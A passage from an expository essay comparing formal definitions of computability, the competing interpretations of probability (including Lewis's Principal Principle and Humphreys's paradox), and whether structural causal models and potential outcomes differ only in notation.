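Unlike confluence, this argument connects a formal definition directly with the informal notion. Critics can still question items on the list. Gandy thought Turing had moved too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a one-dimensional tape. Gödel later objected to the finite number of states of mind, because the mind is "constantly developing". The thesis is only about people who follow fixed instructions, though Gödel may be right about mathematicians in general. Turing did not claim to have proved the thesis, and wrote that all arguments for it were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

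### Could all the definitions share one error?

The logician Georg Kreisel asked of the argument from confluence, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Logicians had made a similar mistake before. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem introduced the primitive recursive functions, which are built from very simple functions by a restricted kind of recursion. For some time people thought these were all the computable functions. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that is not primitive recursive, although anyone could compute it by following rules. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, recall this episode and call the argument from confluence weak.

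#### The squeezing argument

Kreisel found a way to rule out such an error for a different concept, logical validity. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces his argument to a 1967 paper. Informally, an argument in first-order logic is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever its non-logical words mean. Kreisel's reasoning has three steps.

1. If one can derive the conclusion from the premises by the standard rules of proof, the argument is valid, because each rule preserves truth.
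2. If an argument is valid, it has no counterexample among the natural numbers. "Some F are G, so all F are G" does have one, since some even numbers are divisible by four and others are not.
3. If an argument has no counterexample among the natural numbers, one can derive its conclusion by the standard rules. This is a theorem, which follows from the usual proof that first-order logic is complete.

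The first two steps place the informal concept between two exact ones. The third shows that the exact concepts cover the same arguments, so the informal concept must cover them too. The third step is unusual, as Smith explains in *Squeezing arguments* (2010). We can also place "tall" between "over seven foot" and "over five foot", but this does not settle who is tall, because many people are between five and seven foot.

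Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, constructs a similar argument for computability. Every recursive function is computable in the informal sense, since a person could work out its values by rule. For the other half of the argument, Smith uses a very general kind of procedure that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii described in the 1950s. It works on symbols in a network of cells, and the network can change shape during the calculation. The procedure has a finite alphabet and finitely many instructions, and a fixed limit, which can be as large as one likes, on how much of the network it can change and how far it can move in one step. Smith argues that any effective method meets these conditions, because a person with fixed abilities could not carry out a method that broke them. Every function computable in this way is recursive, and the proof codes the network as numbers,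 much as we did with the tape.

This answers Kreisel's question better than confluence does, because two of the three steps are about the informal notion. The claim most open to doubt is that Kolmogorov and Uspenskii's conditions cover every effective method. Dershowitz and Gurevich think an algorithm need not fit the constraints on the states of Kolmogorov-Uspenskii machines.

Smith also recognises a limit on what a squeezing argument can achieve. Ordinary talk of what "can be computed" leaves open whether people or machines do the computing, and whether the time it takes matters. We have to settle these questions before the argument can start, just as Carnap required anyone explicating a word to say first which use of it is at issue. Someone who settled these questions differently could get a different class of functions.

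#### Deriving the thesis from axioms

Around 1934 Gödel suggested to Church that one might state the generally accepted properties of effective calculability as axioms and reason from them. Gandy took a similar approach to machines in 1980, because Turing's analysis does not obviously apply to a machine that changes many symbols at once. He stated four axioms for a broad class of mechanical devices and proved that a Turing machine can simulate any device that satisfies them. Wilfried Sieg later turned Turing's account of the human calculator into four axioms.

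Dershowitz and Gurevich avoid assuming any particular way of storing symbols. They propose four postulates.

1. An algorithm goes through a sequence of states.
2. Each state is a mathematical structure, and it makes no difference which objects the structure is made of.
3. A fixed, finite description governs every change of state.
4. The only operations available at the start are undeniably computable ones, such as basic arithmetic.

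Without the fourth postulate, an algorithm could begin with the answers to an unsolvable problem built in. Dershowitz and Gurevich prove from all four postulates that every numerical function an algorithm computes is recursive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a proof will convince only those who already accept that the axioms describe effective calculability correctly, and that this claim is an unproved thesis of the same kind as Church's. This is true, but the proof still helps, because someone who doubts Church's thesis now has to find an effective method that violates one of the axioms, and a single axiom is easier to judge than the whole thesis.

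### Other uses of confluence

Mathematicians also rely on confluence for purposes other than judging whether a definition is correct, and Chen distinguishes three. The simplest is to guide conjecture. When several definitions have turned out to be equivalent, it is reasonable to expect that the next one will be too. Post ended his 1936 paper with such a prediction.

Chen calls the second use "Rigor Assurance". Textbook writers describe algorithms in ordinary language and leave out the Turing machines, confident that a reader could supply the formal details. Researchers who study infinitely long calculations do the same, although there is no everyday notion of such a calculation. On Chen's view, then, equivalent definitions can be useful even when there is no informal concept for them to capture.

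The third use, "Coding Invariance", is to check that a result does not depend on how someone chose to represent the objects. For example, it is generally hard to tell whether a network has a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every point exactly once. But suppose we always list a network's points in the order of such a route if there is one. The problem then looks easy, because a computer only has to check whether each point on the list connects to the next, but making the list already required solving the problem.

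Something similar happened with quantum computers. A 1993 definition of a quantum Turing machine did not restrict certain numbers in the machine's instructions. Other researchers showed that such machines could solve problems that no ordinary Turing machine can, because the digits of those numbers could encode the answers. A revised version of the definition, published in 1997, restricted those numbers.

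Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, raises a related problem for Turing's analysis. Turing machines work on symbols, so we have to choose which symbols stand for which numbers. Suppose we wrote each number n as n strokes, followed by a star if the nth Turing machine eventually stops. A simple machine could then determine which Turing machines stop by checking for the star, although no Turing machine can determine this from ordinary numerals. To exclude such a notation, we have to require a computable link between symbols and numbers. Rescorla accepts Church's thesis but concludes that Turing's work does not give a conceptual analysis of computability, because the analysis already uses the notion it is meant to explain.

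### Where the agreement ends

The definitions all give the same class of computable functions, but the number of steps a computation takes depends on the definition. A palindrome is a word that reads the same in both directions, such as "level". A one-tape Turing machine can test a word by comparing the first letter with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on, crossing the tape each time. For a word of n letters this takes about n²/2 steps. Frederick Hennie proved in 1965 that every one-tape machine for this task needs at least some fixed multiple of n² steps on long words. A two-tape machine can copy the word onto the second tape, go back to the start on the first, and read the two copies in opposite directions, which takes about 3n steps. For a word of 1,000 letters, the one-tape machine takes about 500,000 steps and the two-tape machine about 3,000.

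The two machines recognise the same words, so they are interchangeable for studying what is computable but not for studying speed. Less precise claims about speed do carry over. Chen quotes Michael Sipser's textbook for the claim that any reasonable deterministic model can simulate any other with only a polynomial increase in running time.

The agreement is also no evidence about devices that do more than follow rules step by step as a person would. Suppose a Turing machine took one second over its first step, half a second over the next, a quarter over the third, and so on. It would complete infinitely many steps within two seconds, and could determine whether any given ordinary Turing machine ever stops by simulating all its steps. Perhaps nobody could build such a machine, but that depends on physics.

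Functions that take other functions as inputs have several inequivalent notions of computability. For example, we might want an operation that takes a function f, whose calculation may never finish for some numbers, and returns 1 if f(0) or f(1) has a value, and otherwise returns nothing. If we have the program for f, we can alternate between steps of f(0) and steps of f(1) until one of them finishes. If we can only request a value of f and wait for it, we might wait forever for f(0) when f(1) would have finished at once. The operation is therefore computable if having a function means having its program, but not if it means being able to request its values one at a time. John Longley and Dag Normann describe several such notions in *Higher-Order Computability* (2015), and some of them, like notions of randomness, each have several equivalent definitions. The problem does not arise for functions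 of numbers, because we can write out a whole number in full before the calculation begins.

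## Probability: one set of axioms, several interpretations

Most mathematicians use the same axioms for probability, but people have disagreed for centuries about what the numbers measure. The definitions of computability, by contrast, look different but pick out the same functions.

Andrei Kolmogorov, whose account of step-by-step procedures Smith used in the squeezing argument, published the standard axioms in 1933. They concern events, which are sets of possible outcomes. When someone throws a die, "even" is the event containing 2, 4 and 6. A function P gives each event a number, subject to three rules:

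1. P(A) is never negative.
2. The event that contains every possible outcome has probability 1.
3. If A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Kolmogorov extended the third rule to infinite lists of events, no two of which can happen together. Mathematicians call this stronger rule countable additivity. For example, a fair coin first lands heads on toss one, two or three with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the whole infinite series adds up to 1, the probability that the coin eventually lands heads. The conditional probability of A given B is the ratio P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

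A fair die and a loaded one both satisfy these axioms, so the axioms do not fix the values of P. They also do not fix what P measures. In the English edition of *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, Kolmogorov (1950) compares the theory to geometry and remarks that any axiomatic theory has "an unlimited number of concrete interpretations". If we cut up a cake and let P be each part's share of the total mass, every axiom holds. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that nobody thinks probability is mass, because mass does not play the right role in our thinking. We expect to use probabilities to judge how often things happen, how confident to be and what to do.

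### Four interpretations

On the frequency interpretation, the probability of heads is the proportion of heads in a long run of tosses. This connects probability to something people can count, as scientists do when they estimate probabilities. It also makes the third axiom easy to understand. If A happened in 20 of 100 trials, B happened in 30, and they never happened together, then one or the other happened in 50. But a coin tossed only once would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, even if it was fair. Richard von Mises and Hans Reichenbach therefore identified probability with the limit the proportion approaches in an infinite sequence.

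A propensity is a physical set-up's tendency to produce a certain outcome. Karl Popper proposed this interpretation in 1957 to make sense of quantum mechanics, which gives a particular radium atom a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. That atom can decay only once, so it has no long run of decays from which to get a frequency. Propensities would also explain why frequencies settle down over repeated trials, since a stable set-up keeps the same tendency each time.

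Other philosophers and statisticians take probability to be a person's degree of belief, or credence. People can have credences about anything, including one-off events such as a particular election, and they use them whenever they decide under uncertainty. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that rational credences must obey the axioms because anyone whose credences break them will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose you are 30 per cent confident that the red team will win a tournament and 30 per cent confident that the blue team will, but only 50 per cent confident that one of the two will. You should then think it fair to pay £3 for a bet that returns £10 if red wins, to pay £3 for the same bet on blue, and to sell for £5 a bet that returns £10 if either wins. If you make all three bets, you pay £6 and receive £5, and you must hand over any winnings from the first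 two bets to settle the third, so you lose £1 whichever team wins.

Probability as logical support is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, whatever anyone believes. The evidence in a murder case might strongly support the butler's guilt even if every juror were irrationally sure of the butler's innocence. Carnap tried to calculate such degrees. In a language with names for three objects and one property, F, there are eight complete descriptions of which objects have F. If we give all eight equal weight, learning that the first object is F leaves the probability that the third is F at 1/2. Carnap preferred to give equal weight to the four possible totals (none, one, two or three objects with F) and to divide each total's weight equally among the descriptions that fit it. Learning that the first object is F then raises the probability for the third to 2/3, so this weighting allows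 learning from experience. But many other weightings also allow it, and it is hard to see how logic alone could justify choosing one of them.

### Carnap's two concepts

In 1945 Carnap argued that much of this disagreement was futile, because "probability" is used for two concepts. The first, which he called probability₁, is the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and is a matter of logic. The second, probability₂, is the long-run frequency of one property relative to another, and is a matter of observation. John Maynard Keynes and Harold Jeffreys had developed theories of probability₁, while von Mises and Reichenbach had developed theories of probability₂. Carnap thought that science needs both concepts and that a definition of one does not compete with a definition of the other.

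Suppose a die has landed on six in 20 of 60 throws. The claim that it will land on six a third of the time in the long run is a forecast, and later throws could count against it. The claim that these 60 throws support a six on the next throw to degree 1/3 is only about those 60 throws. Later throws would add to our evidence, but they would not show that we had misjudged the evidence from the first 60.

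Carnap's argument leaves some of the disputes unresolved. Frequency and propensity theorists both try to define probability as a feature of the physical world, so their definitions compete. Ramsey also had a real disagreement with Keynes. Ramsey could not discern the logical relations that Keynes described, noticed that other people disagreed about them, and used degrees of belief instead. It is also uncertain whether there are exactly two concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tentatively lists three, by separating how far the evidence supports a claim from how confident a person is in it.

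In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), David Lewis agreed with Carnap that there are two concepts of probability but thought Carnap had picked the wrong two. Lewis replaced degree of confirmation with credence, and frequency with chance, meaning a propensity that makes sense for a single event. He argued that chance cannot be frequency, because a series of coin tosses with a 50 per cent chance of heads each time has some chance of producing any proportion of heads.

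### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, and you think the two values equally likely. Your credence in heads is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. You are certain that the chance itself is not 0.5, so your credence cannot be exactly right as an estimate of the chance.

Now the coin lands heads. Your credence that the chance is 0.7 rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.7) / 0.5 = 0.7, because a head was more likely if the chance was 0.7. Your credence in a second head is therefore 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. The chance has not changed, because the toss gave you evidence about the coin without altering it.

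Before either toss, the possible results had these probabilities:

| Two tosses | Chance, if the coin's bias is 0.3 | Chance, if the coin's bias is 0.7 | Your credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Heads, tails | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Tails, heads | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Tails, tails | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Chance and credence both obey the axioms, because each column contains no negative numbers and adds up to 1, and the probability of any larger event is the sum of its entries. The tosses are independent under the chances but not under your credences. If the bias is 0.7, the chance of two heads is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the first toss makes no difference to the second. Your credence in two heads is 0.29, not 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the first toss gives you evidence about the second.

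### The Principal Principle

The calculation took for granted that if you were sure the chance of heads was 0.7, your credence in heads would be 0.7 as well. That seems obvious, but it does not follow from the axioms, which apply to each function separately. Lewis called it the Principal Principle and stated it like this:

C(A | X and E) = x.

Here C is any reasonable credence function for someone who has not yet learned anything, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any admissible evidence. Evidence is admissible if it bears on A only by bearing on the chance of A.

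Lewis explains the condition with a coin that you are sure is fair. You learn that its weight is off-centre and that it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses. If you remain sure that the chance is 50 per cent, your credence in heads should stay at 50 per cent, since earlier tosses matter only as evidence about the chance. But if a reliable witness then tells you that today's toss came up heads, you should be nearly certain that it did, even though the chance just before the toss was 50 per cent. The witness's report is inadmissible because it bears on the outcome directly.

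Chances, like credences, can change, but for different reasons. In another of Lewis's examples, you walk through a labyrinth and toss a coin at each fork. At 11:00 your chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42 per cent, but by 11:30 you have strayed into a region from which the centre is harder to reach, and your chance has fallen to 26 per cent. It fell because of where you are, and would have fallen even if you did not know you were lost.

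Lewis also used the principle to explain why chance obeys the axioms. The principle implies that the chance of an event at a given time is the credence a reasonable person would have in it, given the whole history of the world up to then and a complete theory of how chances depend on history. A function that obeys the axioms still obeys them after we condition it on some information. So chance obeys the axioms because reasonable credence does, and we need not assume this separately.

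Wallmann and Williamson (2019) argue that the principle creates a problem for subjective Bayesians, who accept few constraints on credences beyond the axioms, because letting chances guide their credences can lead to results that violate ordinary standards of what is reasonable. But anyone who uses both chance and credence needs some rule to connect them, because otherwise knowing the chance of rain would not help them decide how strongly to expect it.

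### Frequencies that break the axioms

Long-run frequencies do not fit the axioms as well as credences do. Van Fraassen (1977), in *Relative Frequencies*, considers an endless series of days and, for each day, an event that happens only on that day. Each event has a limiting frequency of 0, since it happens only once in the endless series. But one of these events happens every day, so the event "one of them happens" has a limiting frequency of 1. Countable additivity requires this frequency to equal the sum of the individual frequencies, which is 0.

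Another of his examples shows that limiting frequencies can conflict with Kolmogorov's theory even without infinite sums. The days fall into blocks, each as long as all the earlier blocks together. C happens on every even-numbered day. B happens on even-numbered days in odd-numbered blocks and on odd-numbered days in even-numbered blocks. B and C each happen every other day, so each has a limiting frequency of 1/2. They happen together only on even-numbered days in odd-numbered blocks. Those days make up close to a third of all the days so far at the end of a late odd-numbered block, but only about a sixth at the end of the next block. The proportion keeps swinging between these two values, so "B and C" has no limiting frequency, although Kolmogorov's theory requires a probability for it whenever B and C each have one.

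A frequentist can reply to the first example that countable additivity is optional. Kolmogorov said that he had arbitrarily limited himself to models that satisfy it, and de Finetti rejected it for credences. The second example needs a different reply. Van Fraassen proves that for any countable list of events in a probability space, there is an infinite sequence whose frequencies match all their probabilities. We can represent the whole space by a family of such sequences, which must agree on the frequency of any event they share. This preserves a connection between probability and frequency, but probability is no longer simply the frequency in the actual long run, because there may be no single sequence that has all the frequencies.

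Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, keep the frequency interpretation and change the mathematics instead. When a frequency never settles on one value, they use the values it keeps returning to, which gives a range rather than a single number. For "B and C" the range would run from one sixth to one third.

### Humphreys's paradox

Propensities fit the axioms badly for another reason, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out in 1985. A person exposed to influenza has some propensity to catch it. The axioms let us reverse any conditional probability by Bayes' theorem:

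P(exposed | ill) = P(ill | exposed) × P(exposed) / P(ill).

But it is odd to suppose that someone who is ill today has a propensity to have been exposed last week, since causes have tendencies to produce their effects, not the other way round.

Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, derives a contradiction from this oddity. A source may send a photon towards a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. When the experiment begins, the photon has, for illustration, a propensity of 0.8 to reach the mirror and a propensity of 0.5 to pass through if it reaches the mirror. A photon that never reaches the mirror cannot pass through it. The contradiction concerns the propensity for the photon to reach the mirror, given that it later passes through.

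- By Bayes' theorem it is (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 1, because the photon passes through with probability 0.4 and can do so only by reaching the mirror.
- But Humphreys assumes that what happens later makes no difference to the propensity for an earlier event. On that assumption it is still 0.8.

If we learn that the photon passed through the mirror, we should be certain that it reached the mirror, so 1 is the right credence. The contradiction arises only if we take the number to measure a physical tendency.

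Christopher McCurdy and David Miller reply that Humphreys's assumption is false. On their view, a conditional propensity belongs to the whole apparatus at the start of the experiment, and is about its tendency to produce both events. The apparatus cannot produce a photon that passes through the mirror without reaching it, so the right value is 1, as Bayes' theorem implies. Humphreys thinks this preserves the mathematics by giving up what made propensities dispositions. He also considers other readings of a conditional propensity. If it measures causal influence, the value should be 0, since later events do not influence earlier ones. If it is the propensity at the time of the later event, the value should be 0 or 1, because by then the photon has either reached the mirror or not. Humphreys argues that each reading leads to some version of the paradox.

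Others have proposed different axioms. James Fetzer and Donald Nute devised a separate calculus for causal tendencies. Alfréd Rényi's axioms, which take conditional probability as basic, do not guarantee that P(B|A) exists whenever P(A|B) does. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aidan Lyon notes that even Rényi's system sometimes requires conditional probabilities between events that have no propensity relation.

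Donald Gillies, who understands propensities as tendencies to produce certain frequencies over many repetitions, denies that the paradox forces us to give up Kolmogorov's axioms. In *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, Suárez (2014) argues that a variant of the paradox also affects Gillies's theory, and that the only solution is to stop identifying propensities with probabilities.

The paradox is less of a problem for Lewis's chances than for causal tendencies. He defines conditional chance as a ratio of ordinary chances, so the value of 1 in the photon case is the result of a division and need not be interpreted as a tendency working backwards. But some conditional chances then measure no tendency. A theory of causal tendencies will need to add to the probability calculus, or perhaps replace it.

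### One calculus, two concepts

Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, concludes that each interpretation has its own subject matter, which should determine its calculus. That is a reasonable response to the photon example, but there is good reason for credence and chance to share a calculus. By the Principal Principle, a person who knew all the chances, and had no inadmissible evidence, would have credences equal to them. If the chances violated the probability axioms, that person's credences would too.

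Two people can therefore accept every theorem of probability and still give different answers about the same toss. If the coin's bias is 0.7, one can correctly say 0.5 and the other 0.7, because the first is reporting a credence and the second a chance. Proving more theorems would not settle which of the two "probability" means. The agreement among definitions of computability settles much more, because each definition determines exactly which functions are computable, whereas Kolmogorov's axioms are equally true of chances, credences and the proportions of a cake taken up by its slices.

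The two people also don't have to choose between their concepts. The calculation that gave 0.58 used both, with chances as the hypotheses, credences as the weights, and the Principal Principle to connect them.

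## First view: the causal formalisms differ mainly in notation

Pearl treats structural causal models and potential outcomes as notational variants, so that a theorem in one is a theorem in the other. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that he called the two "logically equivalent" in 2012. The main support for his view is a set of axioms about interventions that can be stated without mentioning equations.

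### The axioms behind Pearl's claim

Three principles hold in every structural causal model whose equations always have exactly one solution.

- **Effectiveness.** Interventions succeed. If someone makes Ana take the drug, she takes it.
- **Composition.** Forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Ana took the drug and recovered, so she would also have recovered if someone had made her take it.
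- **Reversibility.** Suppose two shops react to each other's prices. If fixing the first shop's price at £10 would lead the second to charge £9, and fixing the second's at £9 would lead the first to charge £10, then the second charges £9 when nobody intervenes.

Users of potential outcomes already assume consistency, Y = Y(A), which is the simplest case of composition. The full principle also covers cases where another intervention is in force. For example, it might be true that if someone moved Ben to a new ward, he would take the drug and recover. Composition then implies that he would also recover if someone moved him there and made him take the drug.

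Reversibility depends on the equations having a single solution. If each shop copies the other's price, fixing either price at £10 brings the other to £10, but if neither price is fixed, both shops might charge £8.

David Galles and Pearl proved in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998) that effectiveness and composition are sound and complete for models without feedback. Soundness means the axioms hold in all these models, and completeness means every statement about potential outcomes that holds in all of them follows from the axioms. Models with feedback, like the one for the two shops, also require reversibility as an axiom.

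The computer scientist Joseph Halpern extended these results in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000). He noticed that Galles and Pearl's completeness result holds only for models that share one fixed causal order. To cover all models without feedback, he added an axiom that rules out loops, so that if each variable in a chain affects the next, the last does not affect the first. He also gave versions of the axioms for equations with several solutions or none. A later paper, *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011), corrects a slip in the earlier work by requiring the two variables in reversibility to be different, because otherwise the axiom would imply that a variable has all its possible values at once.

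Someone who accepts these axioms can derive every general truth about potential outcomes that holds in structural models, without writing down a structural equation. Ibeling and Icard proved the same for statements about probabilities. The rules of probability, together with effectiveness, composition and reversibility, yield exactly the theorems that hold in all structural models with unique solutions. This precise version of Pearl's claim is true, but it concerns potential outcomes with composition and reversibility added.

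### Translating in both directions

To get from equations to potential outcomes, we substitute and solve. In the drug trial, a patient's outcome under treatment a is

Y(a) = f_Y(L, a, U_Y).

Under the trial's original equations, for instance, a severely ill patient recovers with the drug if U_Y is below 0.6, and without it if U_Y is below 0.4. A severely ill patient whose U_Y is 0.5 therefore recovers only with the drug, so Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0.

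Leaving a variable out of an equation also translates into a claim about potential outcomes. Suppose the equation for recovery doesn't include which doctor prescribed the drug. Then, for any given severity and treatment, each patient's potential outcome is the same whichever doctor we choose.

We can turn potential outcomes into structural equations by letting the background variable list how each patient would respond to each treatment. With two treatments and two outcomes, there are four types of patient. The structural equation for Y then gives the response listed for the treatment the patient received. The last two columns of the table apply this translation to the two sets of equations that fitted the drug trial equally well.

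| Type | Y(1) | Y(0) | Share, original equations | Share, altered equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Recovers neither way | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

In both columns, the shares of the types with Y(1) = 1 add up to 0.75 and the shares of those with Y(0) = 1 add up to 0.55, as they should.

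Wang and colleagues show how to do this for a whole system of equations. If the equation for Y includes severity, the background variable has to list a patient's responses to all four combinations of severity and treatment, which makes 16 types. A second background variable lists whether the patient would get the drug if severely ill and if mildly ill. The method leaves open whether these background variables are independent.

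If we turn potential outcomes into equations and solve them, we get the same potential outcomes back. If we start from equations instead, the round trip can lose information. Under the original equations, severe patients with U_Y at 0.1 and at 0.3 both recover either way, so the translation gives them the same type and drops the difference between the two values. Someone who thinks U_Y measures a real quantity, such as the strength of a patient's immune response, will count this as a loss. But the types preserve every fact about who would recover under which treatment, and Pearl's claim about theorems depends only on those facts.

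### Single-world intervention graphs

Dawid's approach has no potential outcomes, so it needs a different translation. Thomas Richardson and James Robins supplied one using single-world intervention graphs, which they introduced in 2013 to represent potential outcomes on a causal graph.

We represent an intervention on treatment in the drug trial's graph by splitting A into two halves. One half, still labelled A, is the treatment the patient would get without the intervention, and it keeps the arrow from L. The other half is the value a that the intervention imposes, and it keeps the arrow to Y. We then relabel Y as Y(a), which gives L → A, L → Y(a) and a → Y(a).

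The only route between A and Y(a) now runs through L, so the two are independent given L. This is the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, which users of potential outcomes otherwise have to state separately. The graph also gives the joint distribution of A and Y(a), from which we can calculate what proportion of the patients who took the drug would have recovered without it. Four fifths of these patients were severely ill, so the proportion is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46. The proportion who did recover was 0.66, so the effect among them is 0.20, as in Dawid's calculation.

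Y(1) and Y(0) never appear in the same graph, which is why Richardson and Robins call these graphs "single-world". The graphs therefore don't imply the stronger assumption that treatment is independent of the pair (Y(1), Y(0)).

These graphs can make an implication easier to see. Wang and colleagues describe a causal graph with two successive treatments. Pearl denied in his 2009 textbook that this graph implies a certain independence between a potential outcome and the second treatment, but it can be read off the single-world graph with the help of consistency.

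#### The match with Dawid's system

Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, compare these graphs with the latest version of Dawid's approach. That version has three variables for treatment: the treatment doctors select, the treatment the patient gets, and the regime indicator F. The selected treatment and F together determine the treatment the patient gets, so Richardson and Robins drop that variable. When A stands for the treatment doctors select, the two systems match line by line.

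| Single-world graph | Reformulated version of Dawid's system |
|---|---|
| Distribution of A and Y in the trial | Distribution of A and Y when F = ∅ |
| The imposed value, a | F = a |
| Distribution of A and Y(a) | Distribution of A and Y when F = a |
| Y(a) ⫫ A \| L | Y ⫫ A \| (L, F = a) |

Richardson and Robins describe their reformulation as "essentially equivalent" to Dawid's own proposal. The two differ because Dawid's graphs imply some independences that do not follow from his stated conditions. Suppose a drug affects recovery only by lowering blood pressure, and a hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. Once someone sets the treatment, the chance of recovery at a given blood pressure should be the same whichever treatment was set. Dawid's graph implies this, but his stated conditions do not. The reformulation adds the missing assumption that an intervention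 completely overrides the doctors' choice of who takes the drug.

The match also depends on including the treatment that doctors or patients would have chosen, which Dawid's earlier theory left out. Richardson and Robins imagine a manufacturer that finds lower cholesterol among people who take its dietary supplement. The manufacturer hires a company to confirm this in a randomised trial, and the company rigs the measuring software to give the same result. Cholesterol then has the same distribution among takers in the trial as among takers in ordinary life, which is what the earlier theory required for the comparison in ordinary life to be causal. The later version also requires that people who would have chosen the supplement do no better than others when everyone has to take it. This condition fails if takers had lower cholesterol only because they lived more healthily.

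This match requires consistency only for distributions. Among patients whose doctors would have chosen the drug anyway, recovery must be equally common whether or not someone imposes the drug, but the patients who recover need not be the same individuals. So the match covers only the single-world part of the potential-outcome framework, which leaves out questions like Ana's.

### When potential outcomes have no structural model

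Ibeling and Icard worked out exactly when a potential-outcome model has a matching structural model. They define a potential-outcome model as a set of individuals, a probability for each, and their values for some list of potential outcomes. The list can include recovery with and without a drug but nothing about what would happen if someone changed a patient's age. Structural models, at least as Ibeling and Icard define them, specify a value for every variable under every intervention.

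A potential-outcome model has a structural representation if and only if we can extend it to a full model that obeys composition and reversibility. A full model covers every variable under every intervention. Checking only the outcomes that the original model specifies isn't enough, because a conflict may appear only when we try to fill in the rest.

Composition can fail when one label covers several versions of a treatment. Suppose Dev takes 300 mg of aspirin and his headache goes away, but it would have stayed if someone had made him take 600 mg. A structural model can represent this, because 300 and 600 are different values. Now suppose we merge all doses under the label "aspirin", and the only intervention we consider is giving 600 mg. Dev took aspirin and his headache went away, yet it would have stayed if someone had made him take aspirin. Forcing the treatment to the value it already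 had appears to change the outcome, which violates composition. Merging is harmless if every dose would have the same result for a given person, which users of potential outcomes normally assume.

Ibeling and Icard prove that every potential-outcome model without a structural representation is an abstraction, in this sense, of a finer model that has one. A defender of structural models can therefore always reply to an apparent failure of composition by saying that the variables are too coarse. But the proof constructs the finer model by making a separate copy of each variable for every intervention, which is possible whatever the world is like, so it does not show that the finer details exist. Dev's doses are real and measurable, but in another case the finer variables might not correspond to anything real.

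### An assumption that looked like notation

Their most telling example involves instrumental variables, which economists use when people choose their own treatment. An instrumental variable influences which treatment people get and affects the outcome only through that treatment. In a trial where not everyone follows instructions, random assignment is the instrument. Researchers divide the effect of assignment on the outcome by its effect on which treatment people take. If being assigned to the drug raises the recovery rate by 0.1 and the share who take the drug by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2.

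In the 1990s Guido Imbens, Joshua Angrist and Donald Rubin showed that this ratio equals the drug's average effect among compliers, the people who would take the drug if assigned to it and not otherwise. Besides random assignment, their main assumptions were that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned to do and that assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment. The second assumption is called the exclusion restriction.

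Ibeling and Icard constructed a family of models, one for each number ε between 0 and 1/4, in which both assumptions hold and everyone is a complier. When ε = 0.1, the model has four groups.

| Group | Share | Drug, assignment fixed | No drug, assignment fixed | Drug, assignment left alone | No drug, assignment left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
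| 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A 1 means recovery. The columns headed "assignment fixed" apply whichever way someone fixes the assignment, so the exclusion restriction holds.

In a trial that fixes everyone's assignment, group 1 gains from the drug, group 2 loses, and the others are unaffected, so the effect of assignment on recovery is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. Everyone follows the assignment, so its effect on treatment is 1, and the ratio of the two effects is 0.5. But the effect among compliers compares outcomes with and without the drug when nobody fixes the assignment. In that comparison group 3 gains too, so the effect is 0.65 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.6. The ratio is 0.5 for every value of ε, while the true effect is 0.5 + ε, so the error cannot be detected from the trial.

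The theorem also assumes that a person's outcome under a treatment is the same whether someone fixes the assignment or leaves it alone. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin introduced this assumption in 1996 as a matter of notation. Group 3 satisfies the exclusion restriction but violates this assumption, so the assumption does not follow from the restriction, though it is easy to think it does.

In a structural model the assumption does follow, by a short argument from composition. Suppose we give someone the drug and leave the assignment alone. The assignment still has some value, and by composition, forcing it to that value would change nothing. By the exclusion restriction, forcing it to the other value would give the same outcome. So fixing the assignment either way gives the same outcome as leaving it alone. The table as it stands doesn't violate composition, because it omits what the assignment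 would be if someone imposed the treatment. If we add either value for group 3, composition fails.

Group 3 is strange, and most researchers would happily rule it out. That gives Pearl some support, since it suggests that people who work with potential outcomes reason as if composition were true. But it also means that the two assumptions are enough to prove "the ratio equals the effect among compliers" for structural models, while the proof for potential outcomes needs a third assumption.

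### Markus's objection and Weinberger's reply

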